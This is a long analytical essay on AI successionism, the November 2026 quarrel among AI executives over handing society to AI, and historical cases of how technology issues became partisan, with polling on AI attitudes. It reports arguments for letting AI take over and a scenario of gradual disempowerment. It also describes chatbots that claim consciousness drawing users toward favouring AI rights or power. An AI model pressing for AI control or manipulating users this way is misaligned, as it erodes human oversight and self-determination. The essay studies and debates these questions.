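Many humanists argue from loyalty. A mother doesn't have to prove her son is more valuable than other children before she feeds him. On this view, people may likewise prefer the survival of their own kind without showing that humans are the best possible carriers of consciousness. Successionists can reply that loyalty has justified terrible treatment of outsiders, and that machines could claim the same right to favour their own kind. Humanists who rely on loyalty therefore need to explain what they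 owe to machines that can suffer.

Another objection is that nobody can specify what a successor should preserve. Critics on LessWrong give the example of someone who lists greenness, birdsong and smell as her reasons for loving a forest. An engineer offers her plastic trees and mechanical birds that score higher on all three. She refuses because the list left out some of what she valued. The critics say a list that tried to define love or happiness would also be incomplete.

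Some readers found the comparison unfair. They agreed that a plastic forest is obviously worse, but said that a real forest without ticks or bear attacks might well be better. If so, a worthy successor to humanity could still be possible, even though it is difficult to specify. That difficulty is a reason to wait, because people could build a successor later but could not easily bring humanity back. Waiting could also do harm, if conscious machines suffer under human control in the meantime.

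The argument may reach a point where neither side can say anything more to persuade the other. One LessWrong reader felt no more attachment to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AI systems, and didn't consider either "us". The difference is probably obvious to most parents, but they may struggle to find an argument that would make this reader feel it.

Humanists also disagree with each other. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI and previously advised the White House on AI, argues that people are entitled to go on running civilisation because they built it. He calls his attitude "human chauvinism". *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, published in the Harvard Salient, a conservative student paper, agrees that humans should stay in charge but objects that Ball gives virtue no place in the society he wants to protect. Leon Kass might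 have made the same complaint. A coalition against machine successors could include people who want humans to be free to choose any life and people who think many of those lives are degrading.

### How many people hold the view

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American policy on AI. Vox's reporter attended on condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name, because the guests knew their view was taboo.

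Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson. The audience applauded Faggella's talk loudly, and about two dozen attendees later discussed the end of humanity over drinks.

Vox concluded that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. The symposium is better evidence of the view's influence than of how many people hold it. Faggella chose the guests, and Carson's presence shows that people could attend without agreeing. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that about 100 people attended the San Francisco meeting, a good turnout for a symposium but a tiny part of the industry.

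Landymore's article *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes a Wall Street Journal essay about "cheerful apocalyptics" in technology. The headline can make this group sound larger than the article does, which attributes the attitude only to "some" of the industry's leaders. Jasmine Sun doubts that such views are common inside the AI companies.

More people seem to expect AI to take control than want it to. The writer Ruxandra Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), which describes an employee of a large AI company who thought a benevolent machine would end up ruling everyone. He told her this was "not my preferred outcome", but better than what he feared most, that everyone would die. She found that many people there saw such rule as one of the better possibilities.

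Ball calls the expectation a "silent consensus". He told Axios that it is extremely common in AI safety circles, and that some of those who hold it think the outcome is good. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people hold it because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good. Ball and Teslo offer only impressions, and an outsider could easily mistake someone who has given up hope of human control for a successionist. An anonymous survey could ask AI researchers separately whether they expect AI to take over, whether they would accept it, and whether they want humanity to end.

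### The handover quarrel of November 2026

Ball's essay *The Silent Consensus*, which OpenAI published as his personal view, describes a process close to Duvenaud's gradual disempowerment, in which competition pushes owners to let AI systems run their companies. This could happen even if nobody wanted humanity to be replaced.

That same month Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

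On 25 November Axios reported that executives at rival companies were pushing back against a view they believed was common at Anthropic, that people should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. The article relied on unnamed sources for its account of what Anthropic's employees thought. It also cited an old company slide, disclosed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and remarks by Dario Amodei that people should let AI take over in some life-critical cases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often called for human control of AI and that the company trained its models not to undermine human oversight.

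Amodei rejected the report the same day. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since ancient times that it makes better decisions than democracy. He wrote that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, an argument he said "applies word for word against governance by AI". He was willing to let AI drive cars, design drugs or write software, and accused critics of confusing such tasks with government. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his post at length.

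Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Anthropic's CEO accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". In his view, they repeated slogans about human control without making their products any different. The charge is hard to assess because all these companies compete with one another and have an interest in sounding reassuring.

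Critics outside the companies doubted that a promise of democratic control was enough. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build machines that can replace people, and that the companies have already decided this for everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, writes that most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have nothing better to offer. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, an executive who promises both superintelligence and lasting human control is promising something nobody yet knows how to provide.

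Keeping people in charge could also have drawbacks. According to the Harvard Salient, Ball's proposals include restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The Salient warned that this would create a monopoly, which few people would consider a victory for human freedom.

The quarrel gives some evidence of why people in the industry avoid the subject. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately resent talk of giving machines authority because they fear it will feed a political backlash. For example, Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible candidate for president in 2028, had just told Axios that in the Book of Genesis God gave dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents".

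Yet this culture war was odd because its best-known participants all claimed to be on the same side. Altman had spoken up for human agency earlier that month, and Amodei denied wanting anything else. On 30 November, according to the satirical blog post *We Did Warn You* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed that developers limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Because no leader openly defended succession, the public did not have two camps to choose between, and the companies mostly accused each other of holding an unpopular view.

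### Why the view may spread

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, tried to explain the appeal of successionism in his 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Memetics is the study of how ideas spread. Kulveit argues that people who work on AI, or have friends who do, feel a painful tension between some of their beliefs, such as that they are good people and that their work might kill everyone. The tension grows as advanced AI gets nearer, and ideas that relieve it tend to spread whether or not they are true.

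A story that completely relieves the tension between building AI and believing it could be dangerous should let a person believe that she is a hero, that she is on the right side of history, and that the future will be good. Some popular stories do part of this, such as that it is better for responsible people to build AI first, or that the risk is small. Successionism goes further, because it lets her see even the end of humanity as a success. Kulveit thinks this response is less common than the others but unsurprising.

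He adds that chatbots may help spread milder versions. A chatbot that claims to be conscious and talks about partnership between people and AI can make a user feel protective towards it. Users who want to keep talking to it may become more sympathetic to the idea that machines deserve rights or power, even if nobody designed the chatbot to persuade them.

Kulveit's account predicts that successionism will be most common among people who work close to advanced AI, but that could also happen if those people had thought about the subject for longer. A better test would be to follow people who leave the industry and no longer need to justify their work in it. It would support Kulveit's account if they soon lost interest in a machine successor. Otherwise, the belief probably had another source.

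Several commenters on LessWrong objected that Kulveit was dismissing successionism by explaining why people believe it, without refuting it. One pointed out that someone could dismiss fears of extinction from AI in the same way, by saying that the people who hold them enjoy knowing a momentous secret. Kulveit replied that successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help people predict events or solve practical problems, and because almost no philosophers endorse it. He granted that the spread of beliefs about AI risk was also a strange and interesting case.

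### Whether to oppose it by name

Commenters also argued about tactics. One reader turned Kulveit's analysis into slogans for the other side, including "Love your neighbor, not computers" and "Satan was a flatterer too". The reader then remembered Richard Ngo's warning that the essay could escalate a propaganda war between AI safety and accelerationism, and felt bad about "manufacturing ammunition" for it.

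Another commenter wanted ammunition against successionists, arguing that humanity's survival was at stake and that people who want to win must be prepared to fight. This commenter conceded that ignoring successionists might work if most people continued to find them repellent, but wouldn't rely on that while popular podcasts gave them an audience. A third feared that catchy phrases would polarise people, and preferred to build institutions that earn trust quietly, as bakers do without advertising their bread as free of anthrax.

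Some opponents of AI succession want to make their case to religious and conservative audiences, who already have reasons to believe that humans are special. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, tried this in a talk at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. A Christian who believes that God made people in his image doesn't need a theory of consciousness to reject a machine successor. She can also object to people who would welcome human extinction even if she doesn't think it is likely.

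These audiences may be open to the argument that AI should not replace humanity without trusting the AI safety advocates who make it. *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), published by the Discovery Institute outlet Science and Culture, attacks the philosopher Nick Land for seeking a future without humans and blames the idea on a materialist view of life. But Blaze Media's *The laws freaked-out AI founders want won't save us from tech slavery* (2025), which argues that only God's love justifies humanity's existence, is hostile to effective altruism and to worldwide legal limits on AI. It praises the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark for wanting to listen to religious leaders but distrusts the regulations his allies want.

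Campaigners can also be mistaken for their opponents. *The Tech Giants Whose GOAL Is Human Extinction*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, discusses the Center for AI Safety alongside people who supposedly want a posthuman species to replace us. It links them through the organisation's funding, even though the organisation published the 2023 statement against extinction. The article also quotes Toby Ord's remark that preserving humanity for ever as it is now might squander its legacy. A safety group that denounces successionism should expect such readers to ask what it thinks of Ord, and it will need an honest answer.

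Some safety advocates think the support of half the public would not be enough. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, and a law that only one party supports may not survive the next election. A campaign that wins over conservatives by calling AI developers godless leftists could lose as many allies as it gains. Moore's remark suggests a way to avoid this, since a Democrat appealed to Genesis without attacking the other party. Opposition to machine rule could remain bipartisan if campaigners in both parties avoid claiming it for their own side.

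Attacking successionists can also make them better known. If a national conference denounces a view that a hundred people discuss at a private meeting, many more people will hear about it, and some may like it. This objection is strongest while the view is obscure. It became weaker after Vox published its report and a governor discussed the subject in an interview, because safety advocates could no longer keep the idea from the public by staying silent.

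Duvenaud's forecast gives opponents of replacing humanity a reason to act early. He expects people with little to lose to campaign for AI rights, and defenders of human control to seem increasingly backward. A man with no job or property, whose closest companion is an AI system, might feel he has more in common with it than with the people who own everything. If many people come to feel this way, humanists' best chance of winning will have been before then, while most of the public still agreed with them.

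The forecast concerns a society that doesn't exist yet, and politics in November 2026 was moving strongly in the opposite direction. It should still affect what humanists campaign against. People can want to protect conscious machines from cruelty without wanting them to govern, just as people who oppose cruelty to animals don't usually want animals to govern. If campaigners treat every proposal for AI welfare as a step towards human extinction, people with AI companions may conclude that only the successionists care about those companions.

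## What earlier technologies show about how an issue becomes divided

People who fear that arguments about machine successors would split the public often have climate change in mind. Supporters of the two main American parties once held similar views on it but now disagree sharply. The safety communities have a good reason to say little about the long-run future if open argument about values caused that split, but their silence would prevent much less if the causes were party leaders, money or bad timing. Older disputes over technology can help separate these causes, because some stayed calm even though they touched on sex, disease or the power of industry.

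### Climate change

In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Four years later he signed the United Nations climate treaty. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters thought global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. The two sides disagreed about a fact, though the proposed remedies also raised an old dispute over how far government should restrain business.

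Surveys from 1997 show an early step in the split. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and his colleagues questioned Americans before and after President Bill Clinton's campaign for the Kyoto treaty on emissions. Average opinion nationwide hardly changed, because strong Democrats moved towards Clinton's position while strong Republicans moved away from it.

Money is the most familiar explanation for what followed. Fossil-fuel companies and conservative foundations paid think tanks that cast doubt on the science. The sociologist Justin Farrell analysed more than 40,000 texts that 164 such organisations produced between 1993 and 2013, and found that groups with corporate funding were more likely to publish polarising material. It is harder to show how much of this material reached ordinary Republicans and changed their minds.

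Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested a different explanation. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism for every year from 1986 to 2014, and for every quarter from 2001. They used software to measure possible causes in news coverage, including how often it carried cues from each party's politicians. Changes in scepticism were associated with these cues, especially those from Democrats, and this was also true among Republicans. They concluded that many Republicans became sceptical in reaction to hearing Democrats call for action.

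Figures like these can't prove cause and effect, since Democrats may talk about the climate most when a proposed law is already dividing people. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans, and the results supported their explanation. But the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and seeing a cue in an online survey is only weakly similar to following the news for twenty years.

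The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research centre in California, makes the same argument in an essay. It describes coverage in mainstream conservative outlets as mixed, and says Republicans mostly heard about the danger from politicians they already opposed. If that is right, an accurate and sincere warning can divide people when it comes from a politician one side opposes. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice-president who made a famous film about the climate in 2006, is the obvious example.

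Party cues matter so much on climate change because few voters can check the science themselves. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) explains that people save effort by following their party and preferred news outlets, and may do so without much thought about accuracy. Legislators also react to events. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an automated analysis of speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, found that what they said about climate changed with the news, "both for better and for worse".

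The split made American climate law difficult to pass and easy to reverse. In 2009 the House approved a limit on emissions by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. A large climate law passed in 2022 without one Republican vote, and a Republican Congress cut back much of it in 2025. Bristow and colleagues cite climate change as a case where division weakened a society's response, and the record in Congress supports this. The effect on the climate is less certain. American emissions fell over the same period, partly because gas and renewable power became cheaper than coal, and parties in many other countries never divided so sharply.

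### Where party cues matter less

Party leaders don't control every dispute about science. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two subjects on which American conservatives often reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more likely to doubt climate change, but no more or less likely to accept evolution. Comparisons across periods and countries, along with an experiment, showed that opinion on climate change responded to what political leaders said.

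Religion is the most likely source of doubts about evolution, though Tesler's article doesn't test this. A child may learn at church that God created humans directly, long before she knows which party her parents vote for. A disagreement rooted in religion can therefore last for generations, even if politicians do little to encourage it. An argument about machine successors might be more like the one about evolution than the one about climate change, in which case climate change would be a poor basis for predicting it.

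When party cues do matter, chance may decide which side each party takes. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 4,581 participants in total. Some participants answered questions alone. The others joined one of several separate "worlds", where they could see how earlier participants from each party had answered.

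The parties differed much more in these worlds than among people who answered alone. But a position that Republicans adopted and Democrats opposed in one world sometimes became the Democratic position in another. All the worlds drew on the same kinds of people, so these reversals came from who happened to answer early. This probably applies best to unfamiliar issues, since a few early answers would hardly have reversed the parties' positions on abortion.

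### Two vaccines

The human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and is the main cause of cervical cancer, which kills about 3,000 American women a year. Hepatitis B also spreads through sex and can cause liver cancer. Federal health officials recommended vaccinating all adolescents against hepatitis B in the 1990s, and all girls aged 11 or 12 against HPV in 2006. States across the country added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements without controversy, but the HPV vaccine set off a political fight. Within a few years, dozens of state legislatures had considered requiring it, and all but one had rejected the proposals.

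Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studied how values affect beliefs about risk, thought the fight over the HPV vaccine was avoidable. His research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, accepted that the vaccine touched on people's views about gender, premarital sex and parental authority. But parents could have raised the same objections to the hepatitis B vaccine, and hardly anyone did, so something else must have made the HPV vaccine divisive.

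Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, blame the division over the HPV vaccine on a series of decisions by Merck, which made the first one. Merck asked for a fast review, which regulators could grant only for women, because cervical cancer was the only danger serious enough to justify one. Many Americans therefore first heard of the vaccine as an injection that protected young girls from a sexually transmitted disease, and journalists wrote about whether it would encourage promiscuity.

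Merck then paid for a national campaign to persuade state legislatures to require the vaccine for school. It worked through Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. It also agreed to make large campaign contributions to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who was popular with religious conservatives. Perry ordered schools to require the vaccine. But journalists discovered the contributions, and the Texas legislature cancelled his order before anyone was vaccinated under it. Merck then ended its campaign.

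The hepatitis B vaccine had been introduced more quietly. Public health boards usually decide which vaccines schools require, and interest groups have little chance to influence them. Most parents learned about the vaccine from a paediatrician they had chosen. Kahan and Landrum think the HPV vaccine could have been introduced the same way, since groups on the religious right had promised not to oppose its approval if no legislature made it compulsory. Regulators approved it for boys in 2009, so waiting for a vaccine for both sexes would have taken about three years. But by then Merck might have lost its lead over GlaxoSmithKline's rival vaccine.

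The delay in HPV vaccination was harmful. During the years of the dispute, more than 90% of Americans aged 13 and 14 had received the hepatitis B vaccine. A decade later, HPV vaccination was still below official targets. In 2015 Rhode Island added the HPV vaccine to its school requirements through its health department, as states had done with other vaccines.

Kahan also had evidence from an experiment with more than 1,500 adults. People who valued traditional gender roles and individual choice tended to think the HPV vaccine was too risky, while people with more egalitarian and communal values thought the opposite. Giving both groups the same balanced information drove them further apart. Kahan reported in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that the gap widened when news reports, or the appearance of fictional advocates, suggested that groups were in conflict over the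 vaccine. The gap disappeared when members of both groups formed the same impression of what the experts believed.

The vaccine comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two vaccines differed in other ways. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, so parents could accept that vaccine without thinking about their daughters' sex lives. The states also acted on it a decade earlier, in a different political climate. The comparison shows that a connection with sex isn't enough to start a culture war, but it can't show which of Merck's decisions mattered most or whether the HPV vaccine would have stayed uncontroversial without them.

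The quiet route did not protect the hepatitis B vaccine permanently. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who distrusted vaccines, reopened a question that most parents considered settled. In December 2025, a federal committee whose members he had appointed voted to stop recommending a dose for every newborn.

### A forecast about nanotechnology

Kahan calls the process behind these reactions cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's values and match the beliefs of one's social group. A person who admires business will be reluctant to believe that a factory is poisoning a river, because that would be a reason to restrict it. Someone who thinks business causes inequality will believe it more readily. Both may think they are only looking at the evidence.

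Kahan used nanotechnology, which builds materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, to study this process before the public had chosen sides. Earlier polls had found that the few people who knew about it mostly liked it, so some researchers expected support to grow as others learned about it. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested this prediction on 1,862 Americans in December 2006.

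They measured the participants' values with two questionnaires. One had 12 items on whether people preferred hierarchy or equality, and the other had 18 on whether they put individuals or the community first. About 1,500 participants read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its benefits, such as stronger materials and new treatments for disease, and one on its possible dangers, such as harmful particles in the air and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then said whether they thought the benefits or the risks were greater.

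The extra information made people who valued hierarchy and individualism more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks, and people who valued equality and community less likely to think so, compared with those who had read only the definition. It did not make people more favourable in general. The earlier polls had probably confused cause and effect, because people who already liked technology were the ones who had chosen to read about it.

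Only about 350 people were in the group that received information, so each of the four combinations of values had fewer than 90 members on average. Participants read just two paragraphs and had no time to discuss them with friends. The study is good evidence that values can affect how people interpret new information, but much weaker evidence about how long the effect lasts.

John Gastil, one of the researchers, thought it "fair to anticipate" that people would divide over nanotechnology as they had over nuclear power and climate change. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which had helped pay for the research, published his forecast. Almost twenty years later, nanotechnology is in sunscreens and computer chips, and neither American party has made it a major issue. People in the experiment had been ready to disagree, but no party leader or large campaign turned that readiness into a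 public conflict. Kahan and David Rejeski had warned of such a conflict in 2009 but said it was not inevitable.

Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, describe two further experiments. In one, participants read arguments from fictional experts and tended to accept the views of whichever expert seemed to share their values, whatever position he took. The views of people with different values moved closer together when they saw experts with values like their own on both sides.

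In the other experiment, researchers tried to find a description of nanotechnology that would please everyone. They emphasised that companies could make money by using it to clean up the environment, hoping to appeal to both business-minded people and environmentalists, but this failed. When they described nanotechnology as a defence against frightening dangers, such as biological weapons, people became more afraid of nanotechnology. Friendly wording is therefore an unreliable way to prevent a division.

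### Doubts about cultural cognition

Other researchers have questioned parts of Kahan's theory. According to the theory, people who are better at reasoning can be more polarised because they are better at defending their group's beliefs. In a 2013 experiment, Kahan and his colleagues asked 1,111 Americans to interpret a table of numbers. People who were good with numbers usually interpreted it correctly when it was about a skin cream, but when the same numbers were about a ban on carrying guns, they did well mainly if the correct answer suited their politics.

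In 2021 the economist Emil Persson and his colleagues repeated the experiment with an analysis plan registered in advance, and found no reliable evidence that skill with numbers widened the political gap. People may still favour answers that suit their side, but the claim that intelligence makes this worse now looks doubtful.

The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have raised the more basic problem that many experiments in this field cannot distinguish loyalty to a group from different starting beliefs. Someone who has read for years that new chemicals often turn out to be dangerous will interpret an uncertain report about nanotechnology differently from someone who has read that such fears are usually exaggerated. Both may be trying to reach the truth, with no thought of group loyalty. The nanotechnology study has this weakness too.

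The cause of a division affects what could reduce it. Good evidence could slowly bring people together if they only began with different beliefs, but if they mainly want to protect their standing among friends, it will do little until accepting it stops looking like betrayal.

### Embryonic stem cells

The dispute over stem cells was about values from the start. In 1998 scientists first grew human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. To obtain the cells, they destroyed embryos that were a few days old. Both sides accepted this fact but disagreed about whether destroying an embryo was like killing a person, and whether the hope of curing diseases could justify it.

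Churches and campaigners against abortion gave the first cues on embryonic stem cell research, using arguments they had developed over decades. Congress had banned federal funding for research that destroyed embryos in 1996. In August 2001, President George W. Bush tried to compromise by funding research only on cell lines that already existed. The issue became more partisan in 2004, when Democrats campaigned for wider funding and a son of the late Republican president Ronald Reagan spoke in favor of it at their convention.

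Even then, many politicians crossed party lines. In 2005 the House voted 238 to 194 to expand federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, with 50 Republicans in favour. The Senate passed the bill the next year, 63 to 37, with the support of 19 Republicans. Bush stopped it with the first veto of his presidency, and the restrictions lasted until Barack Obama lifted them in 2009. Research continued with other money, including $3 billion that California's voters approved in 2004. After 2006 scientists learned to turn ordinary adult cells into cells with similar abilities, which made the dispute less urgent.

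This conflict over values delayed some research for several years, but compromise was still possible. Most of the research's opponents in Congress had chosen their side because of earlier arguments about abortion. A fight over a new technology can start quickly when people already have organisations and slogans for it.

Britain debated embryo research earlier and more calmly than the United States. In 1984, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists be allowed to study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Some members of Parliament found any such research immoral. After years of public argument, Parliament accepted the limit in 1990, and the parties let their members vote according to conscience. Religious opponents did not change their minds, but the dispute never divided the main parties as abortion has divided American ones. The two countries differ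 in too many ways for the comparison to prove that the committee or the free vote prevented such a divide. But the British case shows that a country can argue openly about the value of human life and still agree on a law.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the science and warned about costs. The public first heard about the danger from scientists, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before either party had made opposition to such rules part of its identity. In 1985 British researchers reported that ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring.

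Some members of Ronald Reagan's government opposed an international agreement to protect the ozone layer, and newspapers ridiculed a report that his interior secretary had suggested hats and sunglasses instead. Reagan nevertheless supported a treaty. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the Senate approved it the next year by 83 votes to 0. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of the restricted chemicals, had already begun to support international limits and expected to sell substitutes. Every country has since joined the treaty, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

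The ozone dispute briefly became partisan. In 1995 some Republicans in Congress attacked the science and tried to repeal the American ban on CFCs, but they failed. By then the ozone treaty had been in force for six years and industry had invested in replacements, so timing may have protected the policy more than careful language did. In 2022, despite the division over climate change, 21 Republican senators helped to approve an extension of the treaty's limits to other gases.

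Ozone was also an easier problem. A few companies made most of the gases, substitutes were available at a tolerable price, and nobody had to give up a way of life. People feared skin cancer whatever their party. These advantages make it difficult to tell how much the treaty's moral or technical language contributed to its success.

### Whether warnings help

If party cues and misleading campaigns divide people, warning the public in advance might prevent some of the division. The political scientists Toby Bolsen and James Druckman tested this in experiments with national samples of Americans, on fracking and carbon nanotubes, a product of nanotechnology. When people read a claim that politics had made the science uncertain, they gave less weight to what scientists agreed on. Warning them beforehand to ignore such claims reduced this effect, and generally worked better than correcting the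 claims afterwards.

In a study of 2,167 Americans, the psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues found that telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet raised their estimate of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. Also showing them a misleading petition removed almost all of the gain. People kept about a third of the gain if the researchers first warned them that some groups spread false doubt for political reasons, and about two-thirds if the warning also explained what was wrong with the petition.

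A careless warning can create the division its author fears. In a study of about 2,000 people that combined a survey with an experiment, Kahan tested the effect of describing ordinary parents' worries about vaccines as part of a wider revolt against science. Participants who read this message began to divide along the same lines as people do over climate change and marijuana. His group also argued that the message was false, because resistance to childhood vaccines was not growing at the time.

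All of these experiments measured immediate survey answers, and most concerned facts on which scientists largely agree. A warning can help readers ignore a fake petition, but it can't help them decide a moral question such as whether an embryo has rights. Essays that predict a culture war over humanity's future might even have some of the effect Kahan observed, by telling readers that their neighbours will soon be their enemies, though none of these studies tested this.

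### What carries over to the long-run future

Kahan sees a failure when the public cannot recognise what scientists know. A mother who rejects the HPV vaccine because of her politics has misjudged a medical fact, and a trusted doctor might have helped her. But no experiment could tell scientists whether machines should succeed humanity, so people who divide over that question may have understood it and still disagree.

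Hepatitis B vaccination caused little public dispute because health boards and family doctors handled it. But health boards have no authority to decide whether people may upload their minds, and family doctors can't advise parents on what should inherit the Earth. Leicht wants specialists to work out safety rules, which is a much narrower task than answering these questions.

Evolution and stem cells are therefore closer precedents than climate change. They suggest that many religious people would object to a machine successor even if no politician told them to, so silence among AI researchers would not produce agreement. A deep disagreement can still stay out of party politics, as it did in Britain.

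Research on cues is more useful for choosing who should speak about an issue than for deciding whether anyone should. If one party's presidential candidate campaigned against machine successors, some supporters of the other party might become less alarmed by them. This is a guess based on research on climate change, and people's views on humanity's survival may be harder to change. But it gives safety advocates a reason to invite speakers with very different values. A panel on mind uploading could include religious believers who disagree with one another and transhumanists who also disagree among themselves, so that the audience can't choose a position based on which group holds it.

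Merck's experience shows the risks of paying for advocacy and of moving too fast. If people learn about posthuman life from a company with a product to sell, or from politicians it has paid, they will have good reason to distrust what they hear. Philanthropists who fund one side of the argument could arouse the same distrust, even if they expect no profit.

These cases are also a skewed sample. Historians and journalists write about climate change and the HPV vaccine because they caused fights, and few write about the many vaccines that health boards approved without incident. Suppose that 5 of 100 new technologies caused a culture war, and that all 5 raised deep questions of value. If 60 of the other 95 raised such questions too, only about 8% of the value-laden technologies (5 of 65) caused a culture war, and looking at the 5 alone would exaggerate the risk of discussing values. Nobody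 has counted the real cases this way, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

The bias also affects the peaceful cases, which people may not have handled well. Advocates remember the ozone treaty because it succeeded, but may forget issues that stayed quiet because nobody objected when a harmful product remained on sale.

The long-run future may differ most from these precedents in its timing. By the time some Republicans turned against the ozone treaty, governments had already agreed on what to do and companies had adapted. Nobody could settle humanity's ultimate future so quickly, and most people who fear lock-in would not want anyone to. Governments could still agree on narrower rules first, such as requiring a long public process before anyone creates beings meant to replace humans. The safety communities can help prepare such rules, but they can't decide who first influences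 how the public sees the issue.

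## How divided the public and the parties are over AI

By the end of 2026, most supporters of both main American parties wanted the government to regulate AI more. They disagreed more about whom to trust, how fast companies should develop AI, and whether to allow more data centres. Hardly any of these disputes were about machine successors or uploaded minds.

### Concern about AI

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned and 9% were more excited, as McClain and Park report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The concerned share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has hardly changed since.

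Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2023, 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, compared with 46% of Democrats. By June 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%, according to Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), which draws on a survey of 5,023 adults. If Republicans continued to become less worried and Democrats more so, a new gap would open, with Democrats more worried than Republicans.

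Polls on the speed of AI development suggest that the parties may be growing more divided over AI. In a YouGov (2026) survey from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll published in early October, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said it was developing "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The gap was 5 points in the first poll and about 25 in the second. An election campaign took place in between, but the pollsters also used different wording and samples, so it is impossible to tell how much opinion changed.

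People are also divided by age. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while the share fell among people aged 50 to 64. Young people have reason to worry, since 73% of them expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

### Regulation and trust

Most Republicans want more regulation of AI, and an even larger share of Democrats do. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans said too little. In October 2026, the University of Georgia telephoned 1,000 likely voters in the state for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). It asked whether the government should do more to regulate AI, as opposed to companies regulating themselves,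 and 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans said it should.

The parties agree even more about keeping people in charge of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties differed on more familiar subjects, with Republicans caring more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats caring more about the environment.

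Fewer people support caution when pollsters mention that it could mean falling behind. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred developing AI carefully, to manage the risks, over developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries such as China. In September 2026, a Politico poll described in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind. Respondents were split, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

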